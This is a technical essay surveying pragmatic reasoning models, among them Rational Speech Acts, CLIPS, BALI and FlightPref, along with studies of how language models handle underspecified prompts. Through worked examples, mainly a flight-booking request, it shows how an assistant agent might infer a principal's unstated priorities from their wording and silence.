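When the principal says "the cheap one", a literal listener can't choose between flights A and B. A pragmatic listener reasons that a speaker who wanted B would say "evening", which fits only B, twice as often as "cheap", so the probability of saying "cheap" is 0.33. No word fits only A, and a speaker who wanted A would say "cheap" with probability 0.5. The probability of A is therefore 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.33) = 0.6, and the probability of B is 0.4.

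This preference is mild, and it changes with the inputs. *Colors in Context* (2017) explains that the more reliably a speaker chooses the best words, the more a listener should infer when the speaker departs from them. If α is 4, the probability of A rises to 0.89. Adding a cost to "evening" weakens the preference. If the cost is 0.69, which halves the word's appeal, a speaker who wants B is as likely to say "cheap" as "evening", and the listener is back to even odds.

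Priors can outweigh the pragmatic inference. Suppose the principal usually flies in the evening, so B has a prior probability of 0.6 and the other two have 0.2 each, but the speaker still imagines a literal listener who considers all three equally likely. The literal meaning of "cheap" alone would give B a probability of 0.75. Pragmatic reasoning lowers it to 0.67, so the agent should still expect B, even though the choice of word is evidence against it. Scontras and colleagues suggest measuring what a word conveys by this difference, separately from the listener's final belief.

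They also show that, with equal priors, the speaker formula is a product of three factors: whether the words are true, how few possibilities they leave open, and how little effort they take to say. These correspond to Grice's maxims of Quality, Quantity and Manner. RSA can weigh completeness against brevity, which Grice never did, but only once someone has put a number on the effort each utterance takes.

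None of the three factors corresponds to Relation, the maxim on which the Lisbon request mostly depends. The basic model assumes that the conversation is about which of three flights to book and that the speaker knows all the options. But the principal who sent the Lisbon request had not seen a list of flights, and someone who doesn't know about an evening flight can't be expected to mention it. Scontras and colleagues describe extensions in which the listener also infers which question the speaker is addressing, or allows for what the speaker knows, but each extension gives the agent something else to be uncertain about.

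### Do people listen this way?

Frank and Goodman tested RSA by showing people three objects and a single word, such as "blue", and asking them to bet on which object the speaker meant. The bets correlated with the model's predictions at r = 0.99.

In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) looked at where this agreement came from. In about a third of the scenes, the word fitted only one object, so anyone who knew English would get it right. In another 40%, no amount of reasoning could have settled which object was meant. Only about 17% had the structure of the flight example. They then ran three experiments of their own and compared RSA with a literal listener model that used only the words' meanings and how likely people were to mention each object. RSA fitted the answers well, but no better than the literal listener.

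They also describe a replication that used only the critical scenes. One scene contained a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. Of the people who heard "green", 64% picked the green circle, which is the pragmatic reading. Of those who heard "circle", 65% picked the blue circle, against the pragmatic reading. Most people found the blue circle the most noticeable of the three objects.

This is a serious objection to RSA as an account of how people listen, at least in quick online games with strangers, but it matters less for designing an agent. The speakers in these games did choose informative words, but the listeners seldom made use of this. An agent can do the listening itself, but it needs a principal whose choice of words is predictable, and principals will differ. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation*, which used a similar game with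 children and adults as speakers, reports in its title that listeners adjust to the person talking. An agent would need to do the same, with a different α for each principal.

### From single words to whole routes

In *Unified Pragmatic Models for Generating and Following Instructions*, Fried, Andreas and Klein (2017) applied the reasoning from Frank and Goodman's experiment to instructions several sentences long. They trained one kind of neural network to turn instructions into actions and another to describe actions in words. Given an instruction, the first proposes up to 40 courses of action, and the second estimates how likely a person would be to describe each one in the words given. The system then picks the course with the best combined score from both.

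In one example, the instruction was to walk along the blue carpet, passing two objects. The first network on its own passed two objects but went too far, stopping by a sofa. A person describing that route would more likely have said "go to the sofa", so the combined system stopped earlier.

Fried and colleagues used four sets of human instructions, one about navigating hallways and three about manipulating objects. They also ran the method in reverse, generating instructions by choosing wording that would lead a listener to the right actions, and had people follow them. The table gives the percentage of attempts that ended in the right place or arrangement, first without and then with a model of the speaker or listener.

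| Task | System follows a person's instructions | Person follows the system's instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Hallways (whole routes) | 24.8 → 34.1 | 62.8 → 75.2 |
| Beakers of coloured liquid | 69.7 → 72.0 | 29.3 → 75.3 |
| Coloured figures in a scene | 70.9 → 72.7 | 31.3 → 69.3 |
| Tangram shapes | 69.6 → 69.6 | 60.0 → 88.0 |

Modelling the other party helped much more with speaking than with listening. Among the listening tasks, only the long routes improved much, by 9 to 11 points depending on how the researchers set the starting direction. In long routes, one misreading spoils every later step. Ten listeners and ten speakers together beat twenty listeners by 0.5 to 3.1 points, so the improvement didn't come merely from using more networks.

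The networks are long obsolete, and the work is now mainly of historical interest. It showed that RSA's reasoning can work with more than three objects and one word. But every instruction had one correct outcome, so the tests measured how well the system resolved ambiguity and did not include anything a person cared about but left unsaid.

### Planning for two

Fried and colleagues' listener had only words to interpret, but people often act while they talk. Someone who says "Can you hold that door?" is usually walking towards it. In *Pragmatic Instruction Following and Goal Assistance via Cooperative Language-Guided Inverse Planning*, Zhi-Xuan, Ying and colleagues (2024) built an assistant that learns from both words and actions. They call it *cooperative language-guided inverse plan search* (CLIPS) and describe the setting as an assistance game with language.

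One of the two test environments is *Doors, Keys & Gems*, a grid world in which a person wants one of four coloured gems and a robot helps. Locked doors often block the way, and each key opens only doors of its own colour. The robot can fetch keys and unlock doors, but doesn't know which gem the person wants. CLIPS works in four steps.

1. *Joint planning.* CLIPS assumes that the principal has a goal and has worked out a plan for both parties. The plan is noisily rational, favouring pairs of actions with a low expected cost of reaching the goal. The principal simply expects the robot to do its share, which spares CLIPS from modelling what each party thinks the other is thinking.
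2. *Speaking.* Talking takes effort, so CLIPS assumes that the principal mentions only part of the plan. It looks some steps ahead, keeps the actions worth mentioning, such as picking up a key or unlocking a door, and assumes that the principal selects a few of these at random (at most three in the grid world). A language model then estimates how likely a person would be to put that selection into the words the principal used.
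3. *Updating.* All goals start out equally likely. CLIPS multiplies the probability of each by how well its plan predicts what the principal did and said:

   P(goal and plan, given actions and words) ∝ P(goal and plan) × P(actions given plan) × P(words given plan)

4. *Acting.* CLIPS takes the action with the lowest expected cost, averaged over the goals according to their probabilities.

In the third step, CLIPS learns only from the principal's actions and treats the robot's own moves as interventions in the situation. If the robot had stood still so far and counted this as part of the principal's plan, it would conclude that the principal wants a gem that requires no help.

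The fourth step lets the robot help before it knows the goal. In one problem, the principal asks it to unlock a red door, but there are two, and only the first leads to both the blue gem and the green gem. Suppose each gem is equally likely to be the goal. If opening the first door leaves the principal ten steps from either gem, the expected distance is 10 steps. If opening the second leaves six steps to one gem and twenty to the other, the expected distance is 13 steps. The robot should open the first door, even though the second would be quicker if the goal were the nearer gem. CLIPS made the same choice in the actual problem.

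In the case closest to an unstated priority, the principal asks for a single red key but needs two to reach the red gem. CLIPS fetched both, whereas an assistant that took the request literally would have fetched only one.

A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose the plan for the red gem has two actions worth mentioning, fetching one red key and fetching another. The principal might mention the first, the second or both. If these are equally likely, the request will be for one red key two times out of three. Under a plan that needs only one red key, the request will always be for one. If the two goals start out equally likely, a request for one red key makes the one-key goal 60% likely and the red gem 40% likely. But if the principal's movements are also four times as likely for someone heading to the red gem, the probability of that goal rises to 73%, and its plan includes the second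 key even if the principal didn't mention it.

Silence is weaker evidence here than in the flight example. RSA's speaker chooses words to rule out the alternatives, so leaving out "evening" counts against the evening flight. But because CLIPS's speaker mentions a random part of the plan, leaving out the second key is hardly evidence that it isn't needed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure misses some of the reasons a speaker might prefer one wording to another, but it may be more realistic for a hurried principal.

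### How well CLIPS did

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues wrote 30 problems for the grid world and 25 for VirtualHome, a simulated household. In one household problem, the principal puts three plates on the table and says, "Could you get the forks and knives?" The assistant has to work out that this means three of each. The researchers compared CLIPS with versions that used only the words or only the actions, and with assistants that took the words literally. They also asked 100 people, who each judged 15 of the grid-world problems, which gem the principal wanted and how the robot should help.

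| | Probability on the true goal, grid world | Probability on the true goal, household | Correlation with people: goals | Correlation with people: how to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPS | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| Words only | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Actions only | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4V | 0.29 | not tested | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| People | 0.67 | not tested | | |

With four gems, guessing would give the true goal a probability of 0.25, so actions alone were barely informative in the grid world, but they added a good deal when CLIPS combined them with words. A perfect score was impossible because some problems gave too little information to identify the goal. Even so, 97% of the help CLIPS chose was right, and it chose 97% of the help that was needed. The literal assistants scored at most 65% and 54% on these two measures and took about one and a half times as long to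 reach the gem.

GPT-4V, a language model that can read images, did worst. It received only the last frame of each animation and is several generations old, so its score doesn't indicate how well current models would do.

These are good results on a small problem. The grid world has four possible goals and each household scenario has six or twelve, and CLIPS had the full list from the start. It evaluates each goal in turn, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say will not work when there are many more goals, plans and possible requests. They also chose by hand which actions were worth mentioning and wrote the instructions themselves, though they based the scenarios on communication they had observed in earlier exploratory studies. The principal was a program that followed a joint plan until the robot seemed to be no help, so it behaved much like CLIPS's model of a person. The 100 participants judged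 the problems as onlookers and did not work with the robot.

The experiments also provide little evidence about the kind of priority that matters in the Lisbon request. The second key and the third fork are steps towards a goal, so anyone who knows the goal can work them out, but an aisle seat isn't a step towards getting to Lisbon. CLIPS could account for such preferences, because it allows for uncertainty about the principal's costs as well as the goal. In the grid world, it considered four sets of costs to allow for principals who wanted to do more or less of the work themselves. It could handle a dislike of middle seats the same way, but only if somebody had included that dislike in the costs to consider.

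### Goals that nobody listed

Several successors try to do without the list. Zhi-Xuan's (2025) thesis on cooperative machines presents a scalable form of inverse planning, and one of its aims is to learn people's norms and values. *MindZero* (2026) trains a model to watch someone assemble two coloured blocks and generate its own guesses about which blocks they want. The model has to guess at every step, because a helper that waits too long is no use and one that commits too early loses time undoing its mistakes.

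Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, combine words and actions, as CLIPS does. Their system, BALI, helps someone cook. The cook says something like "I want something sweet and healthy" and starts fetching ingredients. A language model proposes fitting dishes, adding and dropping candidates as the cook goes on. The robot looks a few steps ahead for an action that suits the likely dishes, and asks a question when it is too uncertain. Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated meals, with recipes averaging about 23 steps.

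| Method | Unnecessary steps per meal | How often the robot's best guess was right |
|---|---|---|
| Larger language model, using stated preferences | 11.4 | 45% |
| Smaller language model, using stated preferences | 13.1 | 56% |
| Actions only | 11.8 | 50% |
| GOOD, which infers goals from dialogue | 13.4 | 57% |
| BALI without questions | 4.9 | 58% |
| BALI with questions, using the larger model | 3.1 | 79% |

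When it asked no questions, BALI guessed the dish correctly only slightly more often than the methods that ignored the cook's actions. But it wasted far fewer steps, because it planned ahead and chose actions that suited several dishes at once. Most of the improvement in its guesses came from asking questions, about two per meal. The simulated cooks never changed their minds or made mistakes, and the only trials with a real robot were three demonstrations with members of the research group.

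BALI uses a language model to score how well each dish fits the cook's words and actions, but it doesn't model why the cook chose those words over others. GOOD, by Ma and colleagues, is closer to RSA because it has a language model play a user with each candidate goal and estimates how likely that user would be to say what the real user said. GOOD did poorly on the kitchen task, but Ghose and colleagues note that it neither planned ahead nor used the cook's actions, so the comparison doesn't show that modelling the speaker is a mistake.

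*Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) studies how a household robot can learn one user's preferences from a few demonstrations and apply them to vague instructions in new rooms. The model states the preference in words before it plans, so researchers can check whether a bad plan comes from misunderstanding the user or from failing to act on what the model understood.

Recent language models can often fill gaps in instructions without a separate model of the speaker, but the evidence is mixed on whether this makes such a model unnecessary. In *CEMIR vs. FISER*, Hosseynzadeh, Fallah and colleagues (2026) tested models on HandMeThat, a benchmark in which someone does part of a household chore and then makes a vague request, such as "hand me the dusty one". GPT-5 was told to infer the person's goal before choosing an object. It found the right object 81% of the time when the request was unambiguous,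 18% when it had to infer the goal from earlier actions, and 8% when it also had to reason about the choice of words. Adding generated stories and pictures of the scene made no significant difference. Newer models may do better, and Hosseynzadeh and colleagues did not run CLIPS on the same problems. They also cite Tomcat, a system that prompts a language model with worked examples, which matched human participants on a different test of incomplete instructions.

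Another approach trains a language model to reason about the alternatives itself. *PragReST* (2026) does this without human-labelled examples, and the trained model shifts from literal readings towards intended ones. A version trained on the same kind of material, but without instructions to consider alternatives, also improved, so at least part of the benefit comes from training on that material rather than from RSA's way of reasoning.

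### Speakers who cannot be relied on

If the weight of a word depends on why the speaker chose it, an agent should interpret instructions from careful and careless principals differently. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tests this with a block-building game in which two speakers give instructions that sometimes omit a colour or a number, as in "stack three blocks". The natural inference is that the new stack should match the one before it. This is always right for Pragmatic Pia, but wrong for eight of every twelve incomplete instructions from Literal Lisa, who omits details carelessly.

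All three models tested (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) made the natural inference unprompted for 89% to 98% of Pia's incomplete instructions. When asked to rate their confidence, they gave lower ratings for Lisa's instructions than for Pia's, so they had detected the difference.

In a second version, the models could ask a question before building. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10, and asking a question took away 5. Asking therefore guarantees 5 points, while guessing with probability p of being right gives 20p − 10 on average, which is better only if p is above 75%. A good player would always ask Lisa about a missing detail and never ask Pia. The models had the information they needed to model each speaker but did not act on it consistently. Some asked both speakers too many questions, and others guessed when they should have asked.

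Speakers also have to model their listeners. The AI system in *Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) sends short alerts to a person doing an urgent task, and uses a version of RSA to decide how much detail it can leave out. This works only if the person fills in the gaps as the system expects. Principals rely on a similar assumption whenever they shorten a request. A principal who thinks of the agent as an old-fashioned search box will spell out the arrival time, the number of changes and the seat, while one who thinks of it as a seasoned assistant will type ten words. An agent that doesn't know which kind of principal it is working for can't tell how much those words were meant to imply.

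## What wording and silence reveal about priorities

An agent shows its principal three flights, and the principal answers, "I'd like the JetBlue flight." The principal mentions the airline but not the price, the arrival time or the seat. The four accounts disagree about what the agent should conclude.

| Account | From "the JetBlue flight" | From hearing nothing about the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Grice's maxims | The agent needed to know the airline | The principal has no preference, or thinks it too obvious to state |
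| Relevance theory | Knowing the airline is worth the agent's effort | The principal has nothing relevant to add, unless they are unable or unwilling to say it |
| Inverse reinforcement learning | Only which flight the principal chose | Nothing |
| Modelling the speaker | Priorities that make people say "JetBlue" become more probable | Priorities that people usually mention become less probable |

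The third row describes standard inverse reinforcement learning. Jeon and colleagues' general version becomes the fourth account because it treats an instruction as a choice among possible instructions. Most experiments on wording compare these two accounts. None of these experiments tests relevance theory directly, although the theory makes predictions about the same cases.

### Why the principal said "JetBlue"

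*Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) starts from a request for the JetBlue flight among three options. Suppose that flight is also the most expensive. An agent that looked only at the chosen flight would guess that the principal likes JetBlue and may like paying more. But the principal could have said "the expensive flight" and didn't, which suggests that they chose it for the airline. They may well prefer cheap flights and have accepted the higher price to get JetBlue.

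In Lin and colleagues' model, a speaker wants to get the right flight now and to describe their preferences in a way that will help with later bookings.

P(words given preferences) = α × P(words as a way to pick out the best flight) + (1 − α) × P(words as a description of the preferences)

Here α measures how near-sighted the speaker is and is unrelated to the α in Rational Speech Acts (RSA). Suppose, as a simplified example, that the agent thinks its principal is equally likely to like JetBlue or expensive flights. Either "JetBlue" or "expensive" would identify the right flight, so a principal who cares only about today's booking would use each half the time. A principal who is describing their preferences would say "JetBlue" only if they like JetBlue. If α is 0.5, a principal who likes JetBlue says "JetBlue" 75% of the time, and one who likes expensive flights says it 25% of the time. Hearing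 "JetBlue" therefore raises the probability that the principal likes JetBlue from 50% to 75%. If α is 1, the probability stays at 50%, and if α is 0, it rises to 100%.

To test the model, Lin and colleagues collected a dataset called FlightPref, in which pairs of online workers played a customer and an assistant. The customer received made-up preferences on eight features: four airlines, the price, the number of stops, the longest stop, and the time between landing and a meeting. In the first round, the customer described which of three flights they wanted. In each later round, the assistant saw three new flights and could either guess or ask for another description. A right guess earned 25 points, a wrong guess lost 100, and asking lost 20, so customers had a reason to say things that would also help in later rounds. The workers produced 2,568 utterances in 813 games.

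The researchers set aside the 91 highest-scoring games for testing. After each utterance, a model had to pick the customer's favourite from each of 1,000 new sets of three flights.

| What the model learned from | Correct choices among new flights |
|---|---|
| Only the flight that the words picked out | 52.8% |
| Only the words, as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

Guessing would score about 33%, and a model that knew exactly three of the eight preferences would score 60.2%. Inverse reinforcement learning applied to the chosen flight, shown in the first row, scored lowest. Adding the chosen flight to the words raised the score by only 1.3 points, though the difference was statistically significant. The test games came from the pairs who understood each other best, so ordinary conversations might give lower scores.

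The chosen flight became more useful to the model as a game went on. Customers kept mentioning the features they felt most strongly about, so their words gave the model less new information, while each choice still gave it information about all eight features. In one round, the customer's words gave information about price and stops, but the flight they wanted also suggested, correctly, that they liked to have time before the meeting. That preference is the closest the study comes to an unstated priority.

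Some utterances leave the speaker's aim unclear. A customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may like JetBlue in general or may just be identifying a cheap flight. Lin and colleagues calculated that a model would score 62.9% if it were always told whether to trust the customer's words or the customer's choice. Their own model used the same setting, α = 0.5, for everyone.

### Instructions and descriptions

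In *How to talk so AI will learn*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) distinguish *instructions*, such as "Book the 7:40", from *descriptions*, such as "I like to arrive before lunch". The instruction settles today's booking but is little help next month, when there may be no 7:40. The description might fit two of today's flights, but it applies to every later trip. They argue that people choose between the two according to how many decisions the listener will have to make, which they call the *horizon*. A speaker with a horizon of H gives the present decision a weight of 1/H and the rest to decisions that nobody can foresee in detail. With a horizon of four, today's booking gets a quarter of the weight.

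In one experiment, 99 people acted as guides for tourists picking mushrooms. A mushroom's colour and texture determined its value. Green might add two points, blue take away two, and spots add one. The guide saw one patch with three mushrooms and knew whether the tourist would then visit zero, one or three more patches alone. The guide chose from a menu either an instruction, such as "take the spotted green mushroom", or a description, such as "spotted is +1". Across 2,772 messages, guides favoured instructions when the tourist was visiting only the one patch and descriptions when there were more to come.

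The researchers then worked out how well five simulated listeners would choose in other patches after each message. A listener who knew all the values would average 1.75 points.

| How the listener interpreted the message | Average points in other patches |
|---|---|
| Literally | 0.79 |
| Assuming a horizon of one | 0.83 |
| Assuming a horizon of four | 0.91 |
| Knowing the true horizon | 0.93 |
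| Inferring the horizon from the message | 0.94 |

A literal listener who hears "take the spotted green mushroom" learns nothing about other mushrooms and picks at random when that one is missing. A pragmatic listener infers what values would have made that mushroom a good recommendation. All of the improvement came from interpreting instructions this way. Compared with the literal listener, the pragmatic listener that inferred the horizon gained 0.42 points from each instruction but lost 0.07 from each description. The model assumed that guides would exaggerate to steer the tourist, for example by saying "spotted is +2", but real guides nearly always told the truth, so the model gave accurate descriptions too little weight.

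A listener that assumes the wrong horizon can perform badly. In *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022) simulated a speaker who was thinking only of the current patch and a listener that assumed a longer horizon. The listener drew general lessons from remarks meant for one patch, and did worse than a literal listener. The experiment with human guides did not reproduce this, since even the listener that always assumed a horizon of four beat the literal one. But that average includes guides whose tourists did have more patches to visit, so it doesn't isolate the effect of assuming too long a horizon.

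An agent could easily make the same mistake. A principal might ask for "the JetBlue one" because it is the only flight that gets them home for a birthday. If the agent takes the request as a lasting preference, it could keep booking JetBlue for the rest of the year.

Treating the horizon as unknown is safer, and in the mushroom experiment it worked slightly better than knowing the true horizon, because guides did not follow the theory exactly. Milli and Dragan tried a similar idea, letting a robot estimate how much each person was trying to teach it, but this made no difference to its accuracy. They also found that a model can get better at predicting what people do without getting better at inferring what they want. The results may differ because instructions and descriptions are easy to tell apart, whereas a path across coloured tiles gives little sign of whether the person was teaching.

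### How much silence tells an agent

Suppose the principal types only "Book me the cheapest flight to Lisbon on Tuesday", and the agent finds a meeting in the calendar. The principal doesn't mention an arrival time or a seat. What the agent should conclude about each depends on how likely the principal was to care about it in the first place, and how likely someone who cares would have been to mention it. This assumes for now that people who don't care about something never mention it.

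Suppose 90 of 100 principals in this position want to arrive before the meeting. Most think this goes without saying, so only 9 of the 90 mention it. The other 81 say nothing, and neither do the 10 who don't care. The probability that a silent principal cares is therefore 81 out of 91, or 0.89, almost the same as the original 0.9.

For the aisle seat, say that 50 of the 100 want one. They know that an agent can't guess this, so 80% of them ask for it. Only 10 care and said nothing, compared with 50 who don't care. The probability is now 10 out of 60, or 0.17, down from 0.5. If p is the prior probability that the principal cares and m is the share of those who care who would mention it, Bayes' rule gives

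P(cares given silence) = p(1 − m) / [p(1 − m) + (1 − p)]

Swapping the two values of m shows how much depends on them.

| | 10% of those who care would mention it | 80% would mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Prior of 0.9 (arriving in time) | 0.89 | 0.64 |
| Prior of 0.5 (aisle seat) | 0.47 | 0.17 |

Grice's maxims allowed the agent to draw opposite conclusions from the principal's silence about changes of plane. Here, those conclusions correspond to a high value of m if the principal would have mentioned a limit, and a low value if they thought the limit too obvious to mention.

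For passport scans, which almost nobody mentions, m is close to zero, so silence barely changes the prior, and the agent has to get that prior from somewhere other than the request. Unformed priorities are harder to fit into the calculation. Someone who hasn't yet thought about luggage and someone who has decided to travel without any will both say nothing about it, so the agent can't tell them apart by their silence.

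People who don't care about a priority may also speak up. A principal who plans to join the meeting by phone doesn't need to land before it starts, and may well say so because they expect the agent to assume otherwise. If 60% of such people would mention it, only four of the 10 who don't care about arriving in time stay silent. The probability that a silent principal cares is then 81 out of 85, or 0.95, so silence makes the priority more likely than it was before. When most people want the same thing, those who want something else have the most reason to speak, so an agent can take silence as mild confirmation of the usual preference.

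### The rule that unmentioned means unimportant

Some researchers have built systems that assume anything a person leaves out doesn't matter. In *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020), a learner collected coloured shapes without knowing what they were worth, while a teacher who knew the values typed comments. A literal learner updated its beliefs only about what the comments referred to. A pragmatic learner also lowered the value it assigned to every type of object the teacher had not mentioned. With live human teachers, the pragmatic learner reached 42.8% of the maximum score, compared with 34.7% for the literal one. Human learners reached 44.3%, helped by seeing their scores.

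The pragmatic learner also treated a bare phrase such as "pink circles" as praise, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from interpreting silence.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*, used omissions to create extra training data. They asked people which of two mushrooms they preferred and which features had decided it. If someone mentioned only colour and shape, the system assumed that weight hadn't affected the choice, so it swapped the two mushrooms' weights and added the new pair as an example with the same preference. Combined with questions about individual features, this method learned people's preferences from fewer comparisons than the usual approach, which asks only which mushroom they prefer. It helped most when only a few features mattered. It also worked with customers' descriptions from FlightPref, after GPT-4 listed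 the features mentioned in each description. A study with 36 participants, 12 for each type of question, gave similar results.

When a person doesn't mention a feature, Peng and colleagues assume only that the difference between the particular values being compared didn't matter to that person. They considered the stronger assumption that the feature never matters to the person, but didn't adopt it. Under the weaker assumption, a flight agent would conclude that a principal didn't mind one change on Tuesday, rather than that they never mind any number of changes.

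All these experiments favour the rule, because they involve preferences that an assistant can't guess and people therefore need to state. The researchers made up the values of the shapes and mushrooms, and assigned FlightPref's customers random preferences. One customer wrote "more stops good", which few real travellers would. Peng and colleagues also asked people outright which features mattered. The experiments therefore belong in the right-hand column of the table above, where silence is strong evidence. They don't show what an agent should conclude when a principal doesn't mention wanting to arrive on time. An agent that applied the rule to the Lisbon request could decide that its principal doesn't mind missing the meeting.

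Lin and colleagues suggest that later work should study people's real preferences and give the model a sensible prior, such as that people tend to prefer cheaper flights. Studying real preferences would also let researchers measure how often people mention what they care about, which is necessary for calculating what their silence implies.

### How obvious the principal thinks it is

Whether a principal mentions something depends largely on what they think the agent will assume without being told. Relevance theory and RSA take account of this in different ways.

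In relevance theory, what an agent can infer from silence depends on what is mutually manifest, or plain to both sides. If it is mutually manifest that a traveller wants to arrive before a meeting, saying so would take effort to process and change few of the agent's beliefs, so the agent has no reason to expect it. A preference for an aisle seat isn't mutually manifest, so mentioning it would have made the request more relevant. If the traveller was able and willing to mention such a preference but didn't, the agent can infer that the seat doesn't matter, much as a listener who hears "I've written a third of the paper" infers that the speaker hasn't written half.

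What a listener can infer from an omission depends on what the speaker knows. In an example from Wilson and Sperber, Mary, who is allergic to chicken and dislikes most other meat, phones her host to ask what is for dinner. "We are serving chicken" would be more relevant to her than "We are serving meat", because she could conclude more from it. To extend the example, suppose the host says only "meat". Mary can infer that it isn't chicken if the host knows about her allergy. Otherwise, she can't infer this and should ask.

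A principal may also be unwilling to say something. Someone who needs an aisle seat because of a medical condition may prefer not to mention the condition. Wilson and Sperber note that when a person doesn't answer a question, a hearer who knows they are able to answer can conclude that they are unwilling, and a hearer who knows they are willing can conclude that they are unable. An agent can reason this way only if it already knows something about the principal. Relevance theory provides a useful list of reasons for silence (it doesn't matter, it's obvious, the principal couldn't say it or would rather not) but no way to calculate how likely each one is.

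RSA can supply a number. Its speaker weighs how much a remark would help the listener against the trouble of making it. Suppose the speaker believes that the listener already gives a priority a probability of q, and that mentioning it would make the listener certain. If c is the cost of the extra words, the formula for RSA's speaker becomes

P(mentions it, given that they care) = exp(−αc) / [exp(−αc) + q^α]

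With α at 6 and c at 0.45, a speaker mentions the priority 11% of the time if they think the listener already gives it a probability of 0.9, and 81% of the time if they think that probability is 0.5. These figures are close to those in the silence calculation, and they follow from a single rule about when speaking is worth the effort. c could also include embarrassment, so the rule would cover the principal with the medical condition.

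But q is what the *principal* thinks the agent assumes, which may differ from what the agent actually assumes. Basic RSA models usually give speaker and listener the same prior, which hides the difference. Suppose a principal has replaced a human assistant of ten years with a new agent, and takes for granted that the agent knows they want an aisle seat. Then q is about 0.9, so the principal mentions the seat only 11% of the time. When they don't mention it, the agent should still put the probability that they want an aisle at about 0.47. If it assumes that the principal sees it as a stranger, it will put the probability at about 0.16 and probably book the wrong seat.

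RSA also goes wrong in the other direction. If "any seat is fine" is among the things a principal could say, the same formula makes people with no preference say it 81% of the time. Silence would then be equally common among those who care and those who don't, so the agent would learn nothing from it. Real travellers with no preference are unlikely to bother saying so, because they lose nothing whichever seat the agent picks. *How to talk so AI will learn* suggests a better model for this case. It models mushroom guides as choosing words for the results they would bring, and a speaker like that has no reason to discuss a seat they don't care about.

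An agent can't learn from either theory what its principal takes to be obvious. Earlier requests may help, but they can also be ambiguous. Suppose a principal asked for an aisle seat in each of the last nine bookings and doesn't mention one in the tenth. They may not care this time, or they may think the agent must know by now. The second explanation seems more likely, since someone who wanted to change a settled arrangement would expect to have to say so.

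### How language models fill the gaps

Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, measured how often language models meet requirements that a prompt leaves out. They studied developers' prompts for applications that give travel advice, write product descriptions or explain code. For each application, they drew up 20 plausible requirements, partly from real prompts and partly with a language model's help, and human annotators checked that the requirements were worth having. They then wrote prompts that each stated ten of the requirements, and checked the answers against all 20.

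Leaving out a requirement lowered the rate at which models met it by an average of 22.6 percentage points, and by as much as 93.1. But in 41.1% of cases, models still met the unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

| Type of unstated requirement | Cases in which models met it at least 98% of the time |
|---|---|
| All | 41.1% |
| About format | 70.7% |
| Applying only in some situations | 22.9% |

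The models did well on requirements that suit almost any answer, such as opening with a summary. They did much worse on requirements that apply only to some requests, such as warning about weather that might affect a planned activity. Even the 22.9% overstates how well they did, because an answer passed automatically whenever the requirement didn't apply.

These results fit the idea that common preferences are safer to leave unsaid, but they don't show that the models inferred anything from silence. A model trained to open with a summary will do so regardless of what the developer left out or why. The study therefore tests how good the models' defaults are rather than RSA or relevance theory.

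Models met 65.2% of the study's requirements taken from real developers' prompts without being told. So developers often spell out things that a model would do anyway, perhaps because they don't know its habits or don't trust it. An agent working for such a developer should give silence more weight than the calculation for arrival times suggests, because someone who states even obvious requirements would probably have stated any others they had.

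A model's good default behaviour can also disappear when the prompt or the model version changes. The rate at which models met a requirement varied more than twice as much across prompts when the requirement was unstated. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of the same model, the rate fell by more than 20 points for 5.9% of unstated requirements, almost double the share for stated ones. One update to GPT-4o in 2024 made it 48% less likely to write product descriptions that were easy to skim. A developer who had relied on the old behaviour without asking for it would have had no instruction in the prompt to check.

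The models in this study are old, and newer ones probably guess better, but later work finds that omissions still matter. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) removed or blurred details in requests to deep research agents, which search for sources and write reports. A single missing detail often made a report cover less of what the user needed. Removing limits on the scope of the question, or obscuring its technical terms, harmed the reports most. Removing the user's preferences usually did less harm, and often the difference was not statistically significant. The agents may have guessed the preferences, or the preferences may have affected only a small part of each report.

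Models may also give no sign that anything was missing. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) had models write ten programs for each of a set of incomplete coding tasks. On average, the programs differed more than usual, as one might expect if a model recognised that a description allowed several readings. But for between 50.3% and 73.0% of the tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten programs behaved identically. Even when its programs agreed, a model had often settled on the wrong reading of what the user meant, and generating up to 25 programs did not reliably produce the right one.

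### Why not state everything?

If silence is so hard to interpret, a principal might try to leave nothing out, and even a vague mention can help. Huang and colleagues also ran their office and command-line tasks with the constraints stated ambiguously. Judging by their reported averages, agents complied in about 47% of these runs, roughly ten times as often as when the constraints were missing but less than half as often as with full instructions.

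Models tend to follow requirements less reliably when a prompt contains many of them. Yang and colleagues found that models met a requirement 98.7% of the time when it was the only one in the prompt. When the prompt stated 19 at once, the average fell to 85.0% for GPT-4o and 79.7% for a smaller model, Llama 3.3. Some requirements conflicted, but others were met less often for no obvious reason. GPT-4o became 81.3% less likely to use analogies and examples, although nothing else in the prompt ruled them out. Current models can follow longer lists, so the exact figures will have changed. But if a principal adds a line about something the agent would have done anyway, the agent may still become less likely to follow a line that matters.

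A less detailed prompt sometimes gives a better result. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) records 54 cases in which making the description of a coding problem less specific changed Claude Sonnet 4's answer from wrong to right. These cases were selected because they were successes, so they show that extra detail can do harm but not how often it does.

A principal also has to notice a requirement before stating it. Yang and colleagues consider a developer who reads a model's answers to look for problems. Suppose a requirement applies to 20% of requests, the model breaks it half the time when it applies, and the developer notices every violation. Then one answer in ten reveals the problem, so the developer needs to read 29 answers to have a 95% chance of finding it, while someone booking a single flight sees only one answer.

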